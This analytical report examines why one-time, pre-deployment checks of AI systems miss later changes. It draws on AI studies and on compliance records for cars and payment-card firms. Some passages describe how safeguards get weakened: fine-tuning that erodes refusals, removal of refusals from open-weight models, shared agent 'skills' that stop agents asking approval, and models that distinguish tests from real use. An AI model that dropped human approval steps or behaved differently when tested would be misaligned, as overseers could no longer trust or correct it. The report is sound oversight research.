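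Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that a Palo Alto start-up launched a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards, within about a month of the original's release. The company told Wright that it keeps a few limits, such as on text about self-harm. The US government had just introduced a voluntary safety check before release, but the check exempts open-source models.

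### Licence terms lost in reuse

A supplier that cannot stop people from altering a model can still forbid certain uses in the licence. Some AI licences prohibit surveillance or medical decision-making. Developers often drop these terms when they build the model into an application. In their 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that developers replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms in 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application.

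A later study by the same group, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Licences written for AI were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence. Of the 321 applications that use StarCoder and declare a recognisable licence of their own, 314 use a different category of licence.

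These figures concern labels, and a dropped label is not necessarily a breach. An application's licence may cover only the code its developers wrote, and omitting the model's terms does not cancel them. But another developer who reuses the application will see no sign of those terms. The sample is also unusual because it includes only the roughly 7% of Hugging Face models whose publishers declare their training data.

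Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that run on models without safeguards, and found that at least 25.5% of the open models behind them were used in breach of their licences. Breaches would be expected to be more common in this group than among applications generally. Still, California's AI Transparency Act relies on licence terms to keep its hidden marks in place, and the record gives little reason to think that such terms have much effect beyond the first licensee.

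### Customers who retrain a model

The hospital in the example retrained its local copy on prescribing guidelines, which could have weakened the assistant's refusals even though such guidelines contain nothing harmful. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier findings that retraining on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a model's safety. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), researchers retrained two fairly small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems. Both models became substantially less safe, though retraining on harmful material reduced their safety more.

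*DataShield* (2026) suggests why retraining on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. The retrained models recognised harmful requests as well as before, but they had become more compliant with requests in general. The paper also cites evidence that ordinary toxicity filters, including OpenAI's, do not flag the training examples responsible. A supplier that screens its customers' training data for harmful content would therefore miss these examples, and someone would have to test the retrained model to find that its safeguards had weakened.

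Most of this evidence comes from models whose weights are public. Less of it covers retraining through a supplier's own service. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports lower safety scores for three closed commercial models after deliberate retraining on data without harmful content, but the average drop of over 60% also includes the study's open models. All of these results are from laboratories, and they show that a well-meaning customer can weaken a model by accident, but not how many customers have done so.

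OpenAI is closing its self-service retraining. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, since 7 May 2026 organisations that had never used the service have been unable to join, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will be unable to start new retraining. Models that customers have already retrained will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure. The closure removes one way customers can accidentally weaken a hosted model's refusals, but those who still want a specialised model may retrain an open-weight one instead, and no supplier can see that retraining.

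### Customers who loosen settings

The best figures on changes to settings concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve actions before taking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with these permission checks bypassed. At some point, 62% of users have either used the bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some of these commands in advance, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

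Users loosen the settings more as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code, in which new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

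Anthropic offers these settings, so customers who use them are not in breach. But if a safety finding assumes that a person approves every command, it does not apply to at least a quarter of these sessions, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the check.

The remaining approvals may not provide much protection either. Users accept 97% of the prompts, but most prompts are probably for safe commands, so this alone proves little. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment in which 1,053 testers each saw, during a coding session, one permission prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

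Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with its own automated check, so an independent test is useful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that people whom an agent asked for approval allowed 40.3% of the actions that overstepped its task. They stopped the other 60% or so, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The study used seven such actions, and seeing several may have made people more careful, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one. Tiredness cannot explain the whole difference, because Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

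In the same study, some participants wrote their own permission rules. When the agent asked them about an overreaching action, they approved it 66.8% of the time. In the first round, the share of overreach they blocked was 25 percentage points lower than among people who had only the approval prompts. Only 16 people in that round had written rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but customers' own rules are not a dependable substitute for the prompts.

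Software developers may not be typical customers. According to The Decoder, they account for nearly half of agent activity through Anthropic's programming interface, and they are used to adjusting their tools. There seem to be no comparable public figures for hospital filters or recruitment thresholds. Microsoft could presumably count how many of its cloud customers have turned off the shield against jailbreaks, and that percentage would be better evidence about ordinary businesses than all the data on coding agents.

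### Third parties whose instructions customers import

A coding agent can stop asking for approval because of a "skill" it has loaded, even if the customer has changed no settings. Skills are packages of instructions that people share and copy on GitHub, a website for software code. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) analysed 1.53 million skills in English and estimated that about one in 17, or 88,000, contains a line that loosens human oversight, for instance by having the agent publish its changes without asking. About 70% of these lines apply in all circumstances, not only in special ones such as automated tests.

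Most people who write lines that loosen oversight just want their work to run without interruption. The lines spread because others copy the whole skill and rarely edit its instructions about oversight. Sanko and Tian grouped near-identical skills into families and found that 2.4% of the families with loosening lines account for half of all copies. Skills that run shell commands or install software, where a mistake can do more damage, are more likely than others to contain a loosening line.

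The 88,000 figure is rough because software sorted the lines. On a test set, it found 61% of the lines that loosened oversight, and 70% of the lines it flagged did loosen it. No one knows how many of these skills are in use. Some approval steps will also remain whatever a skill contains, because the program around the agent enforces them, although many of the loosening lines have the agent use options that suppress the approval prompts. Instructions that tighten oversight are also more common, making up 36.4% of the oversight lines that Sanko and Tian labelled by hand, compared with 13.3% for those that loosen it.

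### Suppliers' own updates

On 14 August 2026, a week after announcing the change, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones, so the user no longer has to approve each one. Customers who had set a different default kept it, and large companies had to opt in at first. Anthropic has since announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

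The update removed a human approval step for everyone who had never chosen a setting, so a record that lists "a person approves each command" became wrong for them. These users may well still be safer, because in the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people mostly let through. Auto mode also suspends the very broad rules some customers had written to pre-approve commands, so the update tightened some settings that customers had loosened.

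Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves, and may have chosen differently for riskier work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

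The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model worse by making it flatter users, and users could not tell from its name that it had changed. Anthropic's customers could at least read beforehand about the change that affected them and choose a different setting.

OpenAI, like Microsoft, retires whole models on a schedule, and it shut down 15 versions on 23 July 2026. It promises at least six months' notice for models in general release and three for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for preview models, and safety concerns can shorten any of these periods. It will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its name. A European notified body's certificate can last four years, so a system built on such a model could need its model replaced two or three times before the certificate expires.

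OpenAI is also closing its Evals platform, a service for testing models, on 30 November 2026, eleven days before it withdraws that version of GPT-5. Some customers will therefore have to move their tests to another service before they can run them on the replacement.

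## Why can a check at setup miss a later change?

A customer that reruns its tests on a replacement model learns how that model behaves on the day of the tests, but not in the weeks before or after. Computer security researchers call this gap "time of check to time of use". In the textbook case, a program confirms that a user may open a file, an attacker swaps the file for another, and the program then opens the new file, which it never checked.

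With AI systems, the gap between the check and the system's use can last for months. The system can also change without an attacker, because a supplier can alter what surrounds a model without changing the model's name. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a theoretical paper on such changes, concludes that an audit must record the date and the configuration as well as the model.

### Time of check and time of use

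The literature on remote attestation describes the gap most precisely. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, study small devices such as sensors and meters, which someone has to check from a distance. The checker sends the device a fresh challenge, usually a random number. The device combines the challenge with the contents of its program memory and computes a short code from the two:

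$$H = \mathrm{MAC}_{K}(\text{challenge} \,\|\, \text{memory})$$

Ordinary software on the device cannot read the secret key $K$, so it cannot forge the code. The checker compares $H$ with the value that the approved software would produce. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, explains that without the challenge, an attacker could record a correct answer before altering the device and send it again later.

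A correct $H$ shows which software was in memory when the device computed it, but not which software was there earlier or between checks. If a utility checks its electricity meters once per billing cycle, an attacker can load software that reports false readings, then restore the original just before the check. A secret schedule may not help, because the request for a check arrives over a network, and malicious software that detects it can erase itself.

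A fresh answer can also contain old information. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* notes that a machine may have taken its measurements at start-up, long before it signs them, and that its state might change immediately after it produces the evidence. More frequent requests shorten the time such a change can go unnoticed, but can't eliminate it.

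De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon propose a partial remedy, a small hardware component that records when the program memory last changed. The device includes this record in its response to each check. If someone alters a meter's program on the 3rd of the month and restores it on the 29th, the next check shows a change on the 29th. The component doesn't prevent changes. Read-only memory would, but it would also block legitimate updates.

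This system is designed for devices with a few kilobytes of memory, so only the idea applies to a language model. The equivalent would be a change log like the one the EU's logging requirement could produce, provided the customer cannot edit it.

Much AI software doesn't even check a second time. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a recurring weakness it calls "checked once, trusted forever". In one of its examples, the software checks the signature of a coding agent's skill package at installation and relies on that result every time the agent uses the package.

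### What regular checks achieve

How much a second, third or tenth check helps depends on how often systems change. Suppose changes occur at random, and a compliant system has a constant rate $\lambda$ of falling out of compliance per month. The probability that it has changed by month $t$ is

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

Now suppose that someone checks the system every $T$ months, finds every change and reverses it immediately. After each check the probability starts again from zero. The average share of time that the system spends out of compliance is the average of $F(t)$ over one interval:

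$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt = 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

When $\lambda T$ is small, this is roughly $\lambda T/2$, because the probability of a change during the interval is about $\lambda T$, and a change at a random moment lasts for half the interval on average before the next check.

In an invented example, compliant systems change at a rate of 0.02 a month, or about two in every hundred each month. With no check after setup, 51.3% of systems have changed by month 36. Systems spend an average of 11.1% of the time out of compliance with yearly checks and 1.0% with monthly checks. When a yearly check finds a change, the changed system has been answering people's questions for a little over six months on average.

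Real checks miss things. If each check catches a change with probability $q$, some systems are still out of compliance just after it. In the long run, their share $x$ satisfies

$$x = (1-q)\left[1 - (1-x)e^{-\lambda T}\right]$$

and the average over the interval becomes $1 - (1-x)(1 - e^{-\lambda T})/(\lambda T)$. With yearly checks that catch a change half the time, $x$ is 17.6% and the average is 26.7%.

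| Checks after setup, with $\lambda$ = 0.02 a month | Long-run share of time out of compliance |
|---|---|
| None | Rises towards 100% |
| Yearly, catching half of changes | 26.7% |
| Yearly, catching every change | 11.1% |
| Monthly, catching half of changes | 2.9% |
| Monthly, catching every change | 1.0% |

A mediocre monthly check therefore does better than a perfect yearly one, provided that each check has a fresh chance of catching a change the last one missed. In that case, a supplier with a fixed budget might do more good with a short automated test every month than with a thorough audit every year. Repeating a test doesn't help if it never covers the part of the system that changed.

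Engineers who maintain emergency systems use the same calculation. Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a storage tank with a separate safety system that stops it from overfilling. That system can fail without anyone noticing until the tank is about to overflow or someone runs a test, called a proof test. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, engineers calculate the average probability that the system will fail when needed. For a single component with failure rate $\lambda$ and proof-test interval $\tau$, this is about $\lambda\tau/2$.

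Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industry, which requires operators to use this calculation to set how often they run proof tests. An AI regulator could similarly decide what share of time out of compliance is tolerable, then calculate how often to check. At the invented rate, a limit of 5% would require a perfect check about every five months.

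A system also stays out of compliance while it waits to be repaired. To account for this, Lundteigen and Rausand add approximately $\lambda$ times the average repair time if the plant keeps running during the repair. In the invented example, if a customer takes a month to restore a filter after a check finds it switched off, the delay adds about two percentage points. With monthly checks, the system would then be out of compliance about 3% of the time instead of 1%. Quicker repair would help more than weekly checks.

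*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, considers a valve that can be fully tested only every four years, when the plant shuts down. The valve has an illustrative failure rate of 0.016 a year. With only the full test, its average probability of failure is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which detects faults that make up 0.009 of the yearly rate, lowers the average to 0.015. Running the partial test every hour would bring it no lower than 0.014, because the full test would still be the only way to find the remaining faults. In the same way, a supplier could test a model's refusals every hour and never learn that a customer had removed a human approval step.

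The analogy with valves is limited because HSE's equations apply to safety systems that are needed at most once a year, so a proof test will probably find a fault before an emergency occurs. A drug-information assistant gets questions all day, and somebody may ask a dangerous one within an hour of the change. The formula therefore estimates the share of questions that an altered system answers, assuming they arrive at a steady pace, and not the probability that nobody comes to harm.

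The formula also simplifies by assuming that systems change at a constant rate. Suppliers replace models on announced dates, and users of Claude Code loosen their settings as they gain experience, so the real rate jumps on some days and climbs over time. The formula is still useful for comparing schedules, but it cannot predict how many systems are out of compliance until someone measures how often systems change.

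### Why tests miss rare failures

A check can also miss a change when it takes place at the right time and tests the right part. This happens when the change causes failures only occasionally. RVS's *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that the proof-test calculation is mainly meant for hardware, and treats software that responds to demands as a series of independent trials, each with the same probability of failure. Suppose an altered assistant gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000. The probability that at least one failure appears among $n$ random prompts is

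$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of triggering a fault that occurs on one prompt in 1,000, a test needs at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.999$ prompts, which rounds up to 2,995. With 1,000 prompts, the minimum number of questions in China's technical document, the chance is only 63%. For a fault that occurs on one prompt in a million, a 95% chance would require about three million prompts.

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, more than a third of 1,000-prompt tests would miss the fault, but a service that answers 50,000 requests a day would produce about 50 dangerous answers daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an even larger difference in scale, with test sets typically containing hundreds to thousands of requests and deployed language models processing billions every day.

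Jones and colleagues' remedy is to get more information from each test prompt. A model that refuses a prompt once may still answer it on the hundredth attempt, so they estimate the probability $p$ that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour. They then convert this probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger deployment is to produce the harmful behaviour.

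Researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the probability that the worst of 90,000 would elicit such instructions, and came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. A supplier could use such a forecast to decide whether to worry, but it is hardly precise enough for a pass mark. The method also assumes that the test prompts resemble those users will send. Both the test and the forecast would miss a change that affects only an unusual kind of request, such as questions in a language that no tester used.

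Testers have a better chance of finding a failure if they choose prompts that are likely to fail instead of drawing them at random. The figure of 2,995 applies to random prompts, but a tester who suspects that the overdose filter is off needs only a few.

### Customers who know the date

The changes discussed so far have been accidental. A customer who deliberately switches off a safeguard, because it slows the staff down or costs money, will plan around the schedule of checks. If the check comes every January, the customer can restore the safeguard in late December and remove it again in February. The interval formula then no longer applies, because even a perfect yearly check finds nothing, although the system is out of compliance for most of the year.

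*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that suppliers who know the test data in advance can build a model that passes on that data and behaves differently in use. An inspector may therefore need to keep the test data secret, as well as the date of the check.

Game theorists study such situations as inspection games, in which the inspector can't be everywhere and the other party would like to break the rule if nobody is looking. The field began with arms control in the 1960s and later spread to auditing and environmental surveillance, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

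Suppose a customer gains $r$ from a month without the safeguard if nobody inspects that month. If an inspector comes, the customer loses that gain and pays a penalty of $b$ times $r$. With a probability $p$ of inspection each month, breaking the rule doesn't pay when the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain:

$$p\,b\,r > (1-p)\,r, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1}{1+b}$$

If the customer would save €10,000 a month and pay €190,000 if caught, $b$ is 19 and the inspector needs to visit in just over 5% of months, as long as the customer doesn't know which months those will be. If an inspection catches a violation only half the time, the inspector has to visit about twice as often.

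A larger fine can make up for a lower chance of being caught, but only up to a point. A fine of €15 million won't deter someone who is certain that no inspector will come. California's licence clause requires the supplier to act only on a removal it knows about, so the customer's risk depends almost entirely on whether the supplier chooses to look.

Inspectors also have to keep inspecting when everyone seems to comply. Inspections cost money, and an inspector who has found nothing for years may stop. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) shows that in the simplest inspection game, both sides act at random in the only equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Some inspections and some violations therefore always remain. The inspector does better by publicly committing to a probability of inspecting and letting a random draw decide each month. *Recursive Inspection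 Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that the other party then complies as long as any inspections remain.

Once an inspector has used up a fixed number of inspections, however, the other party has nothing to fear and breaks the rule in every remaining period. Suppose the customer who would save €10,000 a month faces an inspector with one visit a year. Under von Stengel's formulas, the inspector has a one in 31 chance of visiting in each of the first eleven months, and otherwise visits in the twelfth. The customer complies until the visit and then removes the safeguard, so violations last about 2.1 months a year on average. If the inspector announced the date, the customer could break the rule in the other eleven months.

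A separate random draw every month works better still. If the chance of an inspection is slightly above 5% every month, regardless of past visits, the customer never reaches a period that is safe from inspection. This averages about 0.6 visits a year, compared with one under a fixed annual schedule. Von Stengel mentions an agreed overall frequency with a public random draw as a possible extension of the model. A regulator would have to accept that some customers get two visits in a year and others none, which can seem unfair to those visited twice.

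An inspection should count as unannounced only if the customer cannot restore the safeguard between learning of the inspection and the test. A manager with access to the settings page could switch a filter back on while the inspector is at reception. The inspector could prevent this by reading the settings remotely before arriving, or detect it by checking the log of changes, which is like the record of memory changes in the meter example.

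Deterrence also works only on people who know they are breaking a rule. The administrator at the invented hospital switched off a filter because it was blocking pharmacists, without weighing a fine against the time saved. A surprise inspection is no better than an announced one at catching such changes, but more frequent inspections catch them sooner. A supplier with both careless and dishonest customers therefore needs frequent checks to catch mistakes and unpredictable checks to deter cheating. Giving each customer a 5% chance of being checked every month would deter the dishonest ones, but an accidental violation would go unnoticed for 20 months on average.

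### What a single check still achieves

There is still a good case for a check at setup, because anyone who checks the system later needs a record to compare it with. In attestation, the verifier compares a machine's measurements with reference values that someone approved earlier. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that a public agency sign a list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rules, prompt template and software, and publish it in a log before the evaluation begins. The agency then cannot quietly redefine the approved configuration.

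*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) presents an audit that compares a model with its declared original to check whether someone deliberately removed its refusals. The audit assumes that the declared original is genuine, so it may find nothing wrong if someone presents an already altered model as the original. Checking the original at setup makes this deception harder, and is usually easier than checking it after several people have retrained the model.

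A dated record also helps to assign liability. Suppose the retailer's recruitment software is found to be biased two years after the sale. If the record shows that the software passed a bias test with its original settings, and the retailer later changed them, a court can at least separate the two companies' contributions. Without the record, the vendor can blame the retailer's changes, and the retailer can claim that the software was always biased. The vendor also has a reason to test carefully before signing the record, since it may become evidence against the vendor.

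The record and the clearer liability help only if somebody looks at the system again, but excluding sellers who cannot pass the check helps even if nobody looks again. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of the systems on offer would fail the check, and that compliant systems fall out of compliance at the rate used earlier, 0.02 a month. If all the systems go on sale without a check, they are out of compliance for an average of 57.2% of the first three years. If a single check keeps out the failing systems, the average for the rest is 28.7%. That is about half as much time out of compliance, although 51.3% of the systems that passed have still fallen out of compliance by the end of the third year.

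The strength of this argument depends on how many sellers would fail and how often systems change afterwards. At a rate of 0.002 a month, only 6.9% of systems would have changed after three years, and a regulator could reasonably spend its money on a better first check instead of repeated ones. That rate may be realistic for a product that nobody can configure, but it is hard to believe for coding agents, whose users often bypass permission checks.

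## What happened with other products that were checked before sale?

People have rechecked cars and companies that handle payment cards, but not AI systems. They found that roughly one in ten to well over half were out of compliance, depending on the product and how strictly they counted.

### Cars that recognised the test

A manufacturer can sell a new car model in the EU only after a national authority has approved the type. The authority has sample vehicles tested, and the manufacturer then certifies that every car it builds matches the approved type. This pre-deployment check covers one configuration of engine, filters and software, which the manufacturer may copy hundreds of thousands of times.

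Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the test and fully ran the emission controls only then. Volkswagen had installed the software in millions of cars, including about half a million in the United States, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Illegal Tampering by Diesel Pickup Owners Is Worsening Pollution*. Nobody altered these cars after sale, so a hash of the software in a customer's car would have matched the approved version, and the car would have kept passing the same laboratory test every year. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where the emission controls were not fully running.

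The Volkswagen case applies fairly directly to AI, since some models can also distinguish a test from ordinary use. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, while a model may learn to make this distinction in training without anyone intending it.

Regulators can at least make a manufacturer that cheats repair its products. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that the engine maker Cummins had installed illegal devices on more than 600,000 pickup trucks, and the settlement requires Cummins to repair at least 85% of them within three years. A company that hosts an AI model could easily meet such a target, but the developer of an open-weight model could not, because it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

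### Trucks that owners altered

Owners can also remove emission controls that worked when the vehicle left the factory. Some want more power or better fuel economy, and others want to avoid maintenance costs. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that more than 550,000 of the heavier diesel pickups had their emission controls removed between 2009 and 2019.

EPA based this figure on sales of "delete tunes", software that reprograms an engine to run without its filters and catalysts, not on truck inspections. Sellers usually tie each copy to one vehicle's identification number, so EPA assumed that each sale meant one altered truck. It confirmed 352,109 of them from sales records. Where EPA had only a distributor's records, it assumed the distributor made 25%, 50% or 75% of the product's sales, depending on how many other shops offered it, and scaled up the count to match. For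 example, a distributor with 1,000 sales and an assumed 50% share would count as 2,000 trucks. This step added the other 205,369 trucks, or 37% of the 557,478 total.

EPA stresses that this is not a national estimate. It had no data for 12 known product lines, and it left out trucks whose owners had reprogrammed the engine but kept the hardware. On the other hand, the market shares it used are rough guesses. EPA also puts the altered trucks at about 15% of diesel trucks originally sold with emission controls, but that figure divides eleven years of alterations by the number of trucks registered in 2016. Counting only confirmed sales gives 9%.

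About half of the alterations took place by the time a truck was three years old, and over 85% by the time it was eight. In Belgium, a private car usually has its first inspection after four years. If Belgian owners behaved like American ones, about half of those who would ever remove their emission controls would do so before the first inspection. If an AI regulator scheduled its first repeat check on the assumption that safeguards wear out gradually, many safeguards could likewise be removed before that check.

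A delete tune also overrides the truck's diagnostic system, so the "check engine" light stays off even when the filters are gone. The owner then controls both the filters and the system meant to report their removal. A customer who runs an AI model on its own machines and keeps its own logs is in the same position. A customer who uses the model on the supplier's servers can switch off a filter but cannot normally edit the supplier's record of the change.

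EPA concentrates on the companies that make and sell these products, since there are far fewer of them than truck owners. In the few years before the 2020 report, the agency resolved more than 70 civil cases covering over a million devices. The maximum civil penalty for tampering was then $4,819 for an individual and $48,192 for a manufacturer or dealer. This approach would work less well against tools that strip the safeguards from open-weight models, because such tools can be free and a user can apply one to any number of copies. Regulators would have fewer sellers to fine and no invoices to help them estimate how many altered copies exist.

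### Filters that the smoke test could not see

Periodic inspections in European countries missed cars without particulate filters. A working filter removes 95–99% of the particulates from a diesel car's exhaust, according to the Dutch research institute TNO (2016). VRT NWS's *Massive DPF fraud in diesel cars unnoticed by inspection centres* found that a replacement filter cost €2,000 or more in Belgium, while some garages would remove the old one for about €450.

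The inspectors used an opacity test, which measures how much light the exhaust smoke blocks. According to the technical reference site DieselNet, modern engines produce so little visible smoke that many diesels pass even without a filter. Engine improvements had made the test useless for detecting missing filters, and running it more often would not have helped.

A better test counts the particles in the exhaust. Boveroux, Cassiers and colleagues measured 757 diesel cars in Belgium for their paper *Impact of Mileage on Particle Number Emission Factors for EURO5 and EURO6*. Each result combined three five-second measurements taken with the engine warm and idling. In 53% of the cars, the exhaust contained fewer than 5,000 particles per cubic centimetre, about the same as the air at the inspection stations, but 15% of the cars exceeded 250,000.

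Flanders then began counting particles at its regular inspections. Between July 2022 and September 2023, 9.3% of the cars inspected (about 82,000 of 881,876) had a defective filter, according to newmobility.news' *Flanders shortens tolerance for replacing defect diesel particle filter* (2023). The rate in Brussels was similar. The Flemish figure doesn't distinguish between filters that owners had removed and filters that had broken, so the share of owners who cheated is probably lower. In Flemish and Dutch data that DieselNet describes, about 10% of ten-year-old cars failed, and the rate rose sharply among older ones.

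The number of failures also depends on the limit. Germany fails a car above 250,000 particles, while Flanders and the Netherlands allow up to a million. The Netherlands had originally planned to apply the stricter limit to newer cars, according to DieselNet's *Netherlands adopts new PTI test for DPF inspections*. The Netherlands lets owners of cars up to model year 2016 avoid the repair if they report that the filter is missing or defective and pay a surcharge on their annual tax. This allows some pollution, but it gives owners a reason to tell the authorities. The retailer with the recruitment software has a reason not to tell them, because it takes on all of a supplier's duties if it admits to a substantial modification.

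A small share of altered products can cause most of the harm. In Boveroux and colleagues' sample, the cleanest 65% of cars produced 0.8% of the particles. EPA calculated that the extra nitrogen oxide from the 557,478 altered trucks in its analysis would equal the emissions of more than nine million additional compliant trucks.

As compliant products get cleaner, the few non-compliant ones account for a larger share of the harm. Hooftman (2020) describes a Flemish campaign that measured lorries' exhaust from the roadside. It found an altered or defective system for reducing nitrogen oxides in 9.5% of lorries built to the Euro V standard and 4.8% of those built to the stricter Euro VI. These lorries raised the Euro VI group's total emissions by 67%, compared with 24% for Euro V. If AI suppliers make their safeguards much better, the few systems without them may also account for a larger share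 of the harm, in which case counting compliant systems would give too favourable a picture.

Inspectors also used measurements of passing traffic to choose which lorries to stop, and their detection success rate rose from 9% to 83%. A supplier that hosts a model could similarly use its customers' requests and settings to choose which customers to check. It has no comparable way to observe a model that runs on a customer's own machines.

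### Measuring inside the car

Euro 7, the EU's new emission law, will require cars to monitor their own emissions. Its first article, as reproduced by EU Monitor, covers initial approval as well as performance in service, on-board monitoring and protection against tampering. IGARR's *Updates to the type-approval of OBFCM devices and OBM system* (2025) summarises the draft rules on monitoring. These set compliance thresholds for approving the monitoring systems and ways of warning the driver. They also provide for "inducement" (pressure on the driver to get a fault repaired) and for communicating environmental data outside the vehicle.

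These rules apply to new types of cars and vans from 29 November 2026, and to all new cars and vans a year later, according to the European Parliament's summary. Buses, lorries and trailers follow in 2028 and 2029. The rules don't affect cars already on the road, so inspectors will need particle counters for many years, and it will take time to find out whether the monitoring works.

The American delete tunes show that monitoring needs protection against tampering, because an owner who can reprogram a monitor can make it report anything. A draft annex from the European Commission lists examples of attacks and countermeasures, and includes a form on which the manufacturer declares that it meets the anti-tampering requirements. The authority therefore relies partly on the manufacturer's word, as it did with Volkswagen, although a manufacturer has less reason to help an owner remove a filter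 than to cheat on its own approval.

Manufacturers do not always add such monitoring voluntarily. According to UN working group minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the car industry's representative said that the technology for detecting removed filters had improved, but that some manufacturers had not used it until the law required them to. AI suppliers could build in a warning when a customer disables a safeguard, but they too may wait for a law, particularly if the warning would annoy customers.

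### Companies that passed their payment-card assessment

A company that handles payment cards is more like an AI customer than a truck owner is, because after it passes an assessment, its staff keep changing the software, settings and procedures that were assessed. The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, has 12 main requirements, such as restricting access to card data. Companies must meet all of them continuously, and many have an assessor confirm this every year.

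Verizon, an American telecommunications company that also does security consulting, has collected the results of interim assessments, which take place several months before the annual one. Nearly all the companies assessed had passed an earlier assessment. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* gives the share of companies that still had every control in place and the average share of controls that were missing.

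| Year | Companies in full compliance | Controls missing, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

In 2023 six in seven companies had let something lapse, but on average the companies still had more than 95% of their controls in place. The first column counts a company with one outdated document as non-compliant, the same as a company that has stopped trying to comply. Neither column measures how dangerous the lapses were. An AI regulator that published only the share of non-compliant companies would cause alarm every year, while publishing only the average share of controls in place would hide the fact that a single missing filter can matter a great deal.

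The steep fall in 2023 is uncertain because it may rest on few assessments. Verizon's *State of compliance* reports 173 assessments in 2020, covering 77,504 controls, or 448 per assessment. If the number per assessment stayed the same, the 29,120 controls reported for 2023 correspond to 65 assessments, and only about nine companies were fully compliant. The same calculation gives 35 assessments for 2022. Verizon considers its 2021 results unreliable because it had little data, and suggests that many companies were preparing for a new version of the standard in 2023. The finding that roughly half or more of the companies fall short in most years is much better supported than any trend.

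Verizon also has an interest in the result, since it sells help with compliance. Its *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights* (2019) tells companies in the Americas that they have a more than 75% chance of needing support. Other assessment firms have contributed data since then, but they sell similar services. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018) notes that the council, which writes the standard, cannot see the survey data. Verizon does not claim that its sample is representative. Some of the apparent lapses may be faults that the previous assessor overlooked and an interim assessor found.

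In every year from 2014 to 2023, companies did worst on the requirement to test their security regularly, and only 47.6% met it in full in 2023. They also struggled to keep an up-to-date inventory of their systems, where the share of missing controls rose from 11.4% to 25.4% in a year. A later inspector relies on both recent tests and an accurate record of what there is to test. If a rule made AI customers responsible for these, they would probably neglect them too.

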